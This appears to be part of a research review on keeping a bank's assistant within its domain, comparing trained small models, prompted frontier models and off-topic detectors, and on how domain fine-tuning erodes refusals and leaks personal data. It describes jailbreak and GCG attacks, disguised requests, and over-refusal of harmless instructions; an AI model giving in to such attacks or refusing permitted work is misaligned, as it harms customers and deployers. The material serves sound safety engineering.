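Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that were trained identically except that one used safe completions and the other used refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. On malicious requests, an automatic grader also scored the safe-completion model more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That scale gives a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition, which guaranteed some of the difference, so the human comparison is better evidence.

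It is less clear that a small model can learn this. The researchers tested only OpenAI's own models and think the method works especially well for stronger ones. To give a partial answer, a model must stop at the right point in its reply, which is probably harder than choosing between an answer and a fixed sentence. For example, an assistant explaining how two funds differ might go on to say that the share fund suits younger customers, which would be a recommendation.

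A more cautious option is to keep the decision to refuse and improve only the refusal message. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to preserve the refusal boundary while making the reply explain the refusal and offer constructive alternatives. The bank's assistant could give a short fixed refusal, then offer something it is allowed to do. The customer gets some help, and the bank can still count refusals by searching for the fixed phrase, but someone also has to check that the rest of the reply contains no recommendation.

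### Training rows for the bank's assistant

The rows below put these findings into practice. They are illustrations, not taken from any of the studies.

| Request | Reply used in training | Why the row is there |
|---|---|---|
| "My new card hasn't arrived." | "I'm sorry about the delay. You can report it missing under Cards in the app, and we'll send another." | An ordinary banking question |
| "How do I kill a standing order?" | "Open Payments in the app, choose the standing order and select Cancel." | A permitted question with an alarming word |
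| "Summarise the charges on this statement." (with the statement attached) | A short summary of the charges | A permitted task that would be out-of-domain with another text |
| "How do your bond fund and your share fund differ?" | "The bond fund lends money to governments and companies. The share fund buys shares in companies, and its value usually rises and falls more." | The permitted half of a boundary pair |
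| "Should I choose your bond fund or your share fund?" | "I can't recommend a fund. I can explain how their risks and fees differ, or arrange a call with an adviser." | The forbidden half of the same pair |
| "Pick a fund for my retirement." | "I can't recommend a fund. I can explain what each one invests in, or arrange a call with an adviser." | The same rule, with the request worded as an instruction |
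| "Write a poem about autumn." | "I can only help with banking." | An unrelated request |
| An anatomy question reworded as a query about a customer's account | "This is really a question about anatomy. I can only help with banking." | A disguised request |

The reply to the disguised request names the request's real subject, in the hope that the assistant learns to look for it. One such example would teach very little, so the bank would need requests that disguise many different subjects. It would also need complicated but genuine questions about accounts, or the assistant might learn to refuse any long question that mentions an account.

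The bank should also choose the loss for each training row according to its content. The KL loss used for the political model preserves the answers a model already gives, so it can't teach the assistant where to find the Cancel button. Rows with facts about the bank need the SFT loss and a reply that staff have checked. The KL loss makes more sense for general explanations, such as what a bond is, if the original model already gives them well.

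None of these studies establishes the right proportion of permitted to forbidden rows for a bank. Yunis and colleagues used equal numbers, as did Li and colleagues, which is a reasonable place to start. The bank can then test the assistant on boundary pairs kept out of training and see whether it mishandles the permitted questions or the forbidden ones. If the assistant refuses to explain how two funds differ, the training data needs more permitted questions about funds, and adding more about lost cards is unlikely to help.

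## Does a trained small model beat a prompted frontier model when the two are compared directly?

Yunis and colleagues did not compare a small model trained on such data with a well-prompted frontier model on the same requests. A bank therefore can't tell from their work whether the frontier model would keep to banking just as well.

A few studies have compared a narrowly trained small model with a prompted large one on the same test. The small model was better at recognising off-topic requests but much worse at deciding which patients a family doctor should send to a specialist. None of these studies reports giving the large model a prompt with worked examples, and the large models in the earlier studies are now well out of date.

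### Staying on topic in conversation

In the NVIDIA study *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow whatever topic limits appear in the system prompt. They had a language model invent 60 situations in each of nine fields, such as health, travel and taxes, then write a system prompt and two conversations for each situation. This gave 1,080 conversations of about 20 turns each. For each conversation, the model also wrote five "distractors", user messages meant to draw the assistant away from its task. In a conversation about booking a flight, for example, one distractor asks how to get a pilot's licence. In the training data, the assistant answers each distractor with a fixed refusal.

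The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3 (8B) and for a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which is too large to count as small here. They tested the models on banking conversations, a domain they had kept out of the training data. For the harder part of the test, two experts in dialogue systems wrote five distractors for each of 20 conversations. Every model, trained or not, received the system prompt for the situation and an instruction to answer unrelated questions only with a fixed sentence. The figures are percentages.

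| Model | Extra training | Distractors declined | Other messages answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 52.5 | 99.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 38.3 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 16.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Data written by Mixtral | 81.0 | 99.5 |
| NVIDIA (43B) | None | 10.1 | 99.1 |
| NVIDIA (43B) | Data written by GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7 | 99.5 |
| NVIDIA (43B) | Data written by Mixtral | 94.9 | 96.7 |

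The trained 8B model declined far more distractors than GPT-4 Turbo and answered almost as many legitimate messages. The test had only about 100 distractors, so each refusal rate could be off by up to ten points in either direction, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

The trained models also degraded less as conversations grew longer. In a separate test on 20 conversations, GPT-4 Turbo answered 14% of distractors placed at the first turn and 19% of those at the ninth. The rate for the 43B model rose from 22% to 86% without the extra training and from 0% to 2% with it.

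These results look better than those of Lei and colleagues, who tried to teach two models to obey boundaries in general and made both worse. Their data covered ten assistants, while NVIDIA's training set covered about 420 situations. The greater variety may explain the difference, although the studies also used different models and produced the target answers differently.

The scoring may have favoured the trained models, because a program counted refusals by searching for phrases those models had learned to use, such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". The paper also prints two versions of the fixed refusal the prompt asked for, and only one contains the listed search phrases.

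Some of the experts' distractors are debatable too. In a conversation about closing an account, one distractor is a question about how many transactions are still pending. Many banks would want their assistant to answer that, because a pending payment can delay the closure. The trained models had learned from thousands of distractors how strictly to apply the limits, while GPT-4 Turbo had only the system prompt.

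GPT-4 Turbo's 52.5% is also a poor estimate of what prompting can achieve with later frontier models. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 95% and 99% of the disguised requests in OffTopicEval. Those requests differed from the ones NVIDIA used, so the figures don't show that either model would beat NVIDIA's trained ones.

### A trained detector against a prompted model

Two later projects trained a detector instead of an assistant. A detector reads the system prompt and the user's message and decides whether the message is off-topic, but it doesn't write the answer.

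Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built off-topic detectors at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They wanted developers to be able to use them before an assistant had any real users, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, about half of them off-topic. They trained two small classifiers on part of this data. One, a bi-encoder built on a model with 33 million parameters, processes the system prompt and user message separately and then compares them, while the other, a cross-encoder, reads them together.

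The test used another 17,201 pairs, also written by GPT-4o. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were off-topic, recall is the share of off-topic messages the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
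| GPT-4o mini, told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

(The printed F1 for the fourth row doesn't match its precision and recall, which give 0.88.)

The cross-encoder did best, but the last two rows matter more for a comparison with prompting. GPT-4o mini gained at least six points when the researchers asked it to label each message instead of answering or refusing it, which brought it level with the bi-encoder. Part of the classifiers' apparent lead over prompting therefore came from giving the prompted model a different task. Chua and colleagues did not report results for GPT-4o itself as a labeller.

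The remaining gap could still matter to a bank. Because half the test messages were off-topic, the precision and recall figures imply that the cross-encoder wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate messages, GPT-4o mini about 5% when labelling, and GPT-4o about 6%. At those rates, they would turn away roughly 1,000, 5,100 and 6,100 of 98,000 legitimate requests, respectively. But the bank's customers will not write like GPT-4o, and Chua and colleagues warn that real use might differ significantly from their generated data.

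### ScopeGuard's claim against newer models

Principled Intelligence claims that its family of detectors beats much newer models. Its model card, *ScopeGuard* (2026), describes two open versions with about four billion parameters each, built on Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The company trained both on the outputs of a closed version. In one example, a customer asks a parcel-tracking assistant whether a late delivery qualifies for a refund. The detector marks the request as restricted and cites the rule against handling refunds.

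The company tested the models on its own benchmark, in English, Spanish, Italian, French and German. The open versions had F1 scores of 90.1 and 89.1 out of 100, averaged over the classes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.4, GPT-5.2 scored 87.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.4.

ScopeGuard's lead over Gemini is therefore between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The card gives neither the number of test requests nor the prompts used for the frontier models, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the lead. With 1,000 requests, a 1.7-point lead could plausibly be luck. The card also doesn't describe the training data. If the same people decided what counted as in scope for both training and testing, ScopeGuard could have learned their criteria in training, while the frontier models had to infer them.

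On two tests of custom policies that the company did not build, the open versions did not consistently win.

| Model | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGuard, built on Qwen3 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| ScopeGuard, built on Gemma 3 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 90.0 |

The Gemma version had the higher score of the two on the company's own benchmark, but on this test it was behind or level with all three frontier models. Only the closed version beat every frontier model on both tests.

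No independent check of the company's main claim appears to exist. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a different small guard model with several others and with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but does not include ScopeGuard among its baselines. Anyone can download the open versions of ScopeGuard and test them on new requests, but outsiders can't repeat the company's test without its benchmark, and the card only promises a technical report. The company's software page, *LLM Guardrails tailored to your Principles*, describes a second generation of ScopeGuard with private models, which outsiders could test only through the company's API.

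### When should a general practitioner refer a patient?

A boundary can also mark the limit of someone's competence. A general practitioner treats many illnesses but must recognise when a patient needs a specialist. This resembles the bank's rule on funds more than an off-topic poem does, because the problem is medical either way and the right action depends on the details.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 2,428 real consultations into a test of this decision. The model plays the doctor, and GPT-4o-mini plays the patient from the facts in the record. The model has at most ten turns, in which it can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. The test set has 284 patients whom a general practitioner could treat and 201 who needed a referral.

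The researchers tested 16 models without examples or extra training. They also trained Qwen2.5 (7B) in two ways, beginning with ordinary reinforcement learning by a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model attempts the same case several times, and training compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. This is a weakness for safety because a single number scores the whole attempt. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and a missed referral loses 0.5, a model that names the disease correctly but treats it instead of referring the patient still gets a reward of 0.5.

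Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a limit instead. It looks for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing actions, that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ε

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost of unsafe decisions and ε is the highest cost allowed. (Chen and colleagues set a similar limit on spending on tests.) Their method, C-GRPO, approximates this by maximising

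J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − ε)

and raising λ while the cost stays above the limit. The more often the model breaks the limit, the more each breach costs it. Chen and colleagues capped λ for safety at 6 to keep training stable, so the method does not guarantee that the model ends up within the limit.

The table gives percentages. "Missed local care" covers patients the model should have treated but did not, which the paper calls unnecessary referrals.

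| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Missed local care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 47.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7 | 77.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 54.1 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 40.4 | 89.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), GRPO | 48.5 | 83.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), C-GRPO | 52.2 | 82.1 | 26.1 |

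Constrained training improved the 7B model's diagnoses by almost 12 points, bringing it close to a version of the model with ten times as many parameters. It improved referrals only slightly. Of the 201 patients who needed a specialist, the original model missed 180, the GRPO model 168, the C-GRPO model 165 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96. The three-patient difference between the two training methods could easily be chance.

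At face value, the C-GRPO model referred 26.1% of the patients it could have treated and only 17.9% of those who needed a referral. Some of the 26.1% may be consultations that ran out of turns rather than referrals, but the figures provide no evidence that the model had learned which patients needed a referral.

The frontier models were also poor at deciding which patients to refer. A model that never referred anyone would have made the right choice for 284 of the 485 patients, or 58.6%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 60.2%, and it missed more than three-quarters of the necessary referrals.

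Medical training for other purposes improved diagnosis but not the choice between treating and referring. Huatuo-o1 (7B), a version of Qwen2.5 trained on medical questions, diagnosed 48.9% of cases correctly, compared with 40.4% for the original. But it chose correctly between treating and referring only 20.6% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original.

GPT-5.4 judged the diagnoses, including its own, and two physicians agreed closely with its verdicts on a sample. A program scored the referral decisions against the labels in the records, so those figures don't depend on a judge. The labels partly reflect the habits of one network of doctors. Training should have given the small model an advantage, because the prompted models had no examples of those habits.

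Despite this result, a 7B model may still be able to learn when to refer patients to a specialist. The training rewarded whole consultations for several things at once, and nobody tried supervised training on pairs of similar patients where only one needs a referral. Comparable boundary pairs worked for political requests.

### Accuracy on a narrow task

Small trained models have a better record on narrow tasks that don't require them to stay within a domain. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained Mistral-7B to decide whether the evidence given with a medical claim supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. Each version was trained on 1,008 examples from either SciFact or HealthVer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given the task without examples or room to reason. The scores are F1, averaged over the three answers.

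| Model | SciFact | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 42.4 |

On each data set, the version of Mistral trained on that data set did best, but its lead over GPT-4o on SciFact is not statistically significant. Of the 450 test claims, Mistral got 48 right that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o got 40 right that Mistral got wrong. A split that close often happens by chance (p = 0.46).

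Kumar also found a flaw that inflates the SciFact scores. Every claim labelled "insufficient" comes with an empty evidence field, so a trained model can give the right answer without reading the claim. All the trained models scored 100 on that label. On claims that the evidence refutes, Mistral scored 78.6, compared with 87.7 for GPT-4o and 89.1 for GPT-5.

Each version of Mistral fell well below GPT-4o when Kumar tested it on the other data set. A bank could accidentally create the same kind of flaw by taking its permitted examples from real customer messages and having a language model write all the forbidden ones. The assistant might then learn to recognise the language model's style.

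### What the comparisons leave open

In these studies, the small model usually had more information about the domain's boundary than the large one. Its training on a thousand labelled requests included examples of how the bank classifies doubtful cases, such as a question about which fund has the lowest fee, whereas a short prompt leaves those cases unspecified. The bank could put twenty of them in the prompt, and some evidence suggests this would help. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether models can detect that a news article doesn't contain the answer to a question about it. Adding two examples to the prompt substantially raised every model's accuracy, though asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better for three of the six models.

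The test requests may also resemble the training requests too closely. NVIDIA's results suggest that having a different language model write the test requests would do little to fix this. The 43B model, trained on distractors from GPT-4 Turbo, declined 99.2% of new distractors from GPT-4 Turbo and 98.1% of those from Mixtral, but only 74.7% of those written by the two experts. Both language models had followed the same instructions. Two-thirds of GPT-4 Turbo's distractors left the permitted topic, compared with only a third of the experts'. The rest of the experts' distractors broke other rules in the system prompt, such as those on the order of the conversation or on forbidden subjects.

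The Singapore detectors show a similar drop. They did about as well on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models as on those from GPT-4o. But when Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three existing collections with randomly chosen system prompts, the cross-encoder flagged only 74% to 83% of them. The bi-encoder, which had done slightly worse on the generated test, flagged 86% to 99%. A ranking based on generated requests may therefore not hold for real ones. The paper gives no results for GPT-4o on these collections, so it's unclear how the prompted model would have compared with the detectors.

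A good score for labelling requests also doesn't show how an assistant will behave in conversation. *Evaluating Cultural Norm Scope Awareness in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case from another field. Llama models recognised almost every universal norm when asked to classify it, yet in conversation they accepted more than 70% of statements that treated the same norms as local. The scores for ScopeGuard and the Singapore detectors are useful to a developer who plans to put a detector in front of an assistant, but they are weak evidence of whether a small assistant trained to answer customers would keep to its domain.

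Finally, the makers of the frontier models in these tests have since released newer ones, and a bank starting today would not choose Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 as its small model. Newer large models might close the gap on off-topic requests, or newer small models might widen it.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

No published study found so far combines current models, carefully developed prompts with examples, and a test focused on difficult requests. The table summarizes the studies that tested a boundary.

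| Study | Strongest prompted models | Examples in the prompt | Boundary pairs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | None | No | About 20 turns |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-4o | None described | None described | Single messages |
| *ScopeGuard* | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | No | Up to 10 turns |

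The bank could run a better test itself by giving two teams the same written policy and the same set of labelled requests. One team would train the small model on the requests. The other would write a prompt for the frontier model, choosing examples from the requests, trying different wordings and reminders, and keeping whatever worked best on a separate development set. Both teams should get a similar amount of time, because comparing a month of training with an afternoon of prompt writing would mostly measure effort.

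The bank should also test the small model with the best prompt and no training. In NVIDIA's study, this comparison showed that the gain from 16.1% to 81.0% came from training rather than from Llama 3's general ability. If the frontier model's owner allows fine-tuning, the bank could also train that model on the same requests to learn how much of any difference came from training and how much from size.

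People who haven't seen the training data should write the test. It should include ordinary questions from real customers, boundary pairs about funds, disguised requests, and kinds of off-topic request that appear in neither the training data nor the prompt. Some of these should come late in long conversations, and some should follow an earlier breach, because OffTopicEval found that one breach can make the next more likely.

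Staff should then judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and count refusals however they are worded. They should also mark whether the in-domain answers are correct, and the bank should compare the two models at similar acceptance rates.

The test has to be fairly large because only requests that one model handles correctly and the other doesn't can show a difference between them. Suppose the small model alone fails on 5% of the forbidden requests and the frontier model alone fails on 3%. The bank would need about 1,600 forbidden requests for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should also train the small model more than once, because in López-Ávila and colleagues' study a new random seed alone could change over-refusal by more than the difference the bank is trying to detect.

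## How long does a trained boundary last, and what else does narrow training change?

If the small model wins such a comparison and the bank deploys it to customers, the result applies only to the version that was tested. The bank will later want to teach the model about new accounts, compress it to run on cheaper machines or offer it in a second language, and any of these changes could shift the boundary. Training may also have changed behaviour that the comparison didn't measure, such as whether the assistant still refuses to help with fraud.

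Discussions of this problem often confuse training for domain skill with training for the boundary. Training for domain skill gives the model good answers to learn from, such as thousands of chats in which a bank's staff helped customers. Training for the boundary also includes requests it should decline. Most of the evidence on lost safety comes from training for domain skill, so it applies directly to a bank that fine-tunes on customer chats and leaves the boundary to the system prompt, but only partly to one that also trains on refusals.

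### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

The finding goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the developer meant no harm. They suggested that the new training may overwrite what earlier safety training taught, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless.

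Domain training could weaken a model's refusals because every example in the data rewards an answer. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, so the odds of a refusal over an answer are 9 to 1. If training multiplies the odds of an answer over a refusal by 20, whatever the request, the odds become 9 to 20 and the model refuses only 31% of the time. A test on banking questions would miss this damage, because a model that already answered a question about fund fees 99% of the time would hardly change on it.

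Each token in a reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and one that starts "Sure" usually continues as an answer. Later work by Qi and others, cited in Paramkusham's *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), found that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of the reply. If so, a fairly small change to those tokens could undo the training's effect.

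A model may still recognise harmful requests after its refusals weaken. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version trained on medical data, using a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. At the layer they examined, the medical version's signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker, and almost all of the loss came from earlier layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that domain training weakened the refusal mechanism without removing it.

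### How much safety do models lose?

In the study closest to a bank's assistant, *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%, and the models complied with more harmful requests. The decline was worst when the training messages contained personal data.

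Refusals fell less in a clinical assistant with three billion parameters. In *SafeTune* (2026), training on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so the drop in refusals could not be detected from the exam score.

Paramkusham found much smaller changes. He trained LoRA adapters for three models on medical exam questions, legal texts and financial questions, then gave each model 200 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, averaged over three training runs.

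| Model | Before training | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama (1B) | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so its refusals could not decrease. For the other two models, the rate rose by an average of 3.3 points, including runs on deliberately corrupted data. Gemma also lost 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama gained about 2 points after training on law or finance.

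The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported a collapse, with Llama failing to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. The model had in fact been refusing with a curly apostrophe in "can't", and the program that counted refusals searched only for a straight one. With that corrected, the figure is 10.2%. (One passage of the revised paper still repeats the old number.)

Differences in training data and prompt format could explain why Choudhari and Singh found so much more damage than Paramkusham. They trained on conversations in which an agent helps a customer, while much of Paramkusham's data consists of exam questions and labelled texts. Paramkusham also trained with one prompt format and tested with each model's own chat format. A deployed assistant would normally use the format it was trained with, so his figures may understate the damage a bank would see.

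Domain training does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones, and seven of these broke medical ethics rules less often than their general counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

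That average combines gains and losses in safety. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma's 4B version was less safe than the general model, but its 27B version was safer. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which examined 100 models, also describes the changes as unpredictable. A bank therefore can't assume that a base model's published safety results still hold after training.

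The choice of starting model probably matters at least as much. In the robot study, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Among the open models, newer and larger ones did better. Even before domain training, a small open model is often less safe than the frontier model it would replace.

Prompting did little to fix this. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to the prompts of the 17 worst models, telling them to be responsible, and the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one of these models, the 4B MedGemma, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. However, the reminder was generic and didn't mention any of the forbidden actions.

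Safety also involves more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model did worse on all six measures, which included handling contradictory information, resisting emotional pressure and treating demographic groups fairly. A bank's assistant with similar damage might stay within banking but accept a wrong figure when an upset customer insists on it.

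### Does training for the boundary do the same damage?

Boundary training includes refusals, so it doesn't only teach the model to answer. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals and permitted examples together, general safety improved slightly, and over-refusal was the greater risk. But Qwen-3 (4B) almost entirely stopped refusing after Lei and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of answers and refusals.

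A working boundary would also make some of the lost safety irrelevant, because an assistant that declines requests outside banking should also decline to give bomb-making instructions. But a customer might ask how to split cash deposits so that the bank won't report them. That request is about banking, so unless the boundary data covers such requests, only the model's earlier safety training would lead it to refuse. The bank should therefore include harmful banking requests in its training data and its tests.

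Adding a ready-made set of "safety data" may not achieve this. Paramkusham tried three ways of using Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. None of them made Gemma or Llama safer on average:

- Mixing preferred replies into the domain data raised the share of harmful requests not refused by 9.6 points on average. For Gemma trained on finance, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave 2%, 15% and 69.5%.
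- A round of DPO changed almost nothing. Its loss stayed at about 0.693, the value at which DPO starts, so the model had learned almost nothing from the pairs.
- Adding a separately trained safety adapter left the rate nearly unchanged but cost Gemma another 4 points on TruthfulQA.

The likely reason is that most preferred replies in HH-RLHF are helpful answers. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter to Gemma without domain training, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Bianchi and colleagues got much better results with a few hundred harmful requests paired with safe replies.

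### The training objective and the amount of training

If the damage comes from rewarding answers, it should grow with more training and depend on the training objective. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested this by training models on harmless material in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives, then trying five kinds of jailbreak on each model.

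Up to about 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference to safety. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, safety varied more by objective, and models trained with SFT or DPO became more vulnerable as their skill improved. A bank could easily train on that many tokens. If the 4,096 examples in the IBM study averaged 100 tokens each, one pass over them would be about 410,000 tokens.

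The most resistant models at that scale came from odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which the paper writes as

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ log σ( log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) )

where y⁺ is the preferred reply to a request x and y⁻ is an unsafe one. The first term teaches the task, and the second penalises the model when it doesn't clearly favour the safe reply. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit instruction to behave badly to some of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will link bad behaviour to that instruction and not show it elsewhere.

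After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The ORPO model was slightly safer but much worse at mathematics, solving 60.0% of the problems compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

The paper's averages are less clear-cut than its conclusion that the training objective becomes a primary driver of safety. In mathematics, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 11.5% with a KL penalty, averaged over all attacks and amounts of training. In the other three subjects, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, and these differences are within the margins of error. ORPO and DPO training also included unsafe replies as examples to avoid, while SFT did not, so the comparison varies the data as well as the loss.

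Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how training changed the models' answers to personality questions. After the longest training, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements that express narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change. This gives some support for using a KL loss on examples where the bank wants to keep the model's existing answers.

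### Personal data in the training set

A model trained on real customer chats may leak the names, addresses and account numbers they contain. In Choudhari and Singh's study, models trained on messages with personal data gave harmful replies that also leaked such data at double-digit rates. Some models leaked identifiers when answering philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles in the training messages reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

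Other studies find that leakage depends on the data and the model. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning let an attacker recover more personal details about a named person, and that larger models generally leaked more. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found more leakage after training on one synthetic data set. Total leakage fell after training on a small set of pathology reports, but the model revealed more names. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found no consistent effect of fine-tuning on leakage of training data.

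Fine-tuning can also make a model mishandle information it hasn't memorised. *Privacy Collapse*, by Goel, Emde and colleagues, reports that harmless fine-tuning, such as training for greater helpfulness, can lead a model to pass personal information to tools that shouldn't receive it or carry it from one context into another. The affected models still scored well on standard tests of safety and usefulness, so a bank would have to test for these leaks separately.

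Prompting a frontier model keeps the bank's chats out of the model's weights, although the model can still reveal customer data in its prompt. A bank that trains its own model should first remove personal data from the examples. Choudhari and Singh regard this as a safety measure in its own right, because their models kept more of their refusals when trained on examples without personal data.

### Repairing the damage

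The quickest repairs edit the trained weights directly. Task arithmetic, for example, takes the difference between two sets of weights, chosen so that the difference represents safer behaviour, and adds a multiple of it to the model. In *SafeTune*, adding a small multiple took about three seconds and raised the clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, with almost no change in its exam score. In another run, with the edit applied at full strength, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and scored 20.7% on the exam, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

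Chhabra and colleagues use a more selective edit, called SPECTRA, which copies the refusal direction r from the original model into the fine-tuned one. For a table of weights W, the new table is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength of the edit and Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. If the table's old output was h, the new output is

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

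A harmful request should make rᵀΠh large and push the model towards refusing, while an ordinary question should barely change it. The edit needs no further training.

The researchers tested it on five public models. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, first with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and then with harmful requests from the model's own field. The last column gives the change in wrongly refused everyday instructions.

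| Model and domain | GCG, before → after | Harmful requests in the domain, before → after | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B), medical | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B), law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 (7B), finance | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2 (9B), medical | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2 (9B), finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

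The repair worked very well on Gemma and only partly on two of the Llama models. The researchers tuned its settings for each model, so a developer would have to do the same. They measured false refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions, so the results don't cover permitted requests close to the boundary.

SPECTRA also can't restore a domain boundary as it stands, because the original model never refused to write poems and so has no such refusal to copy. In principle, the bank could compute a direction from out-of-domain and in-domain requests in its own trained assistant and copy that direction after an update, but no published test of this has turned up.

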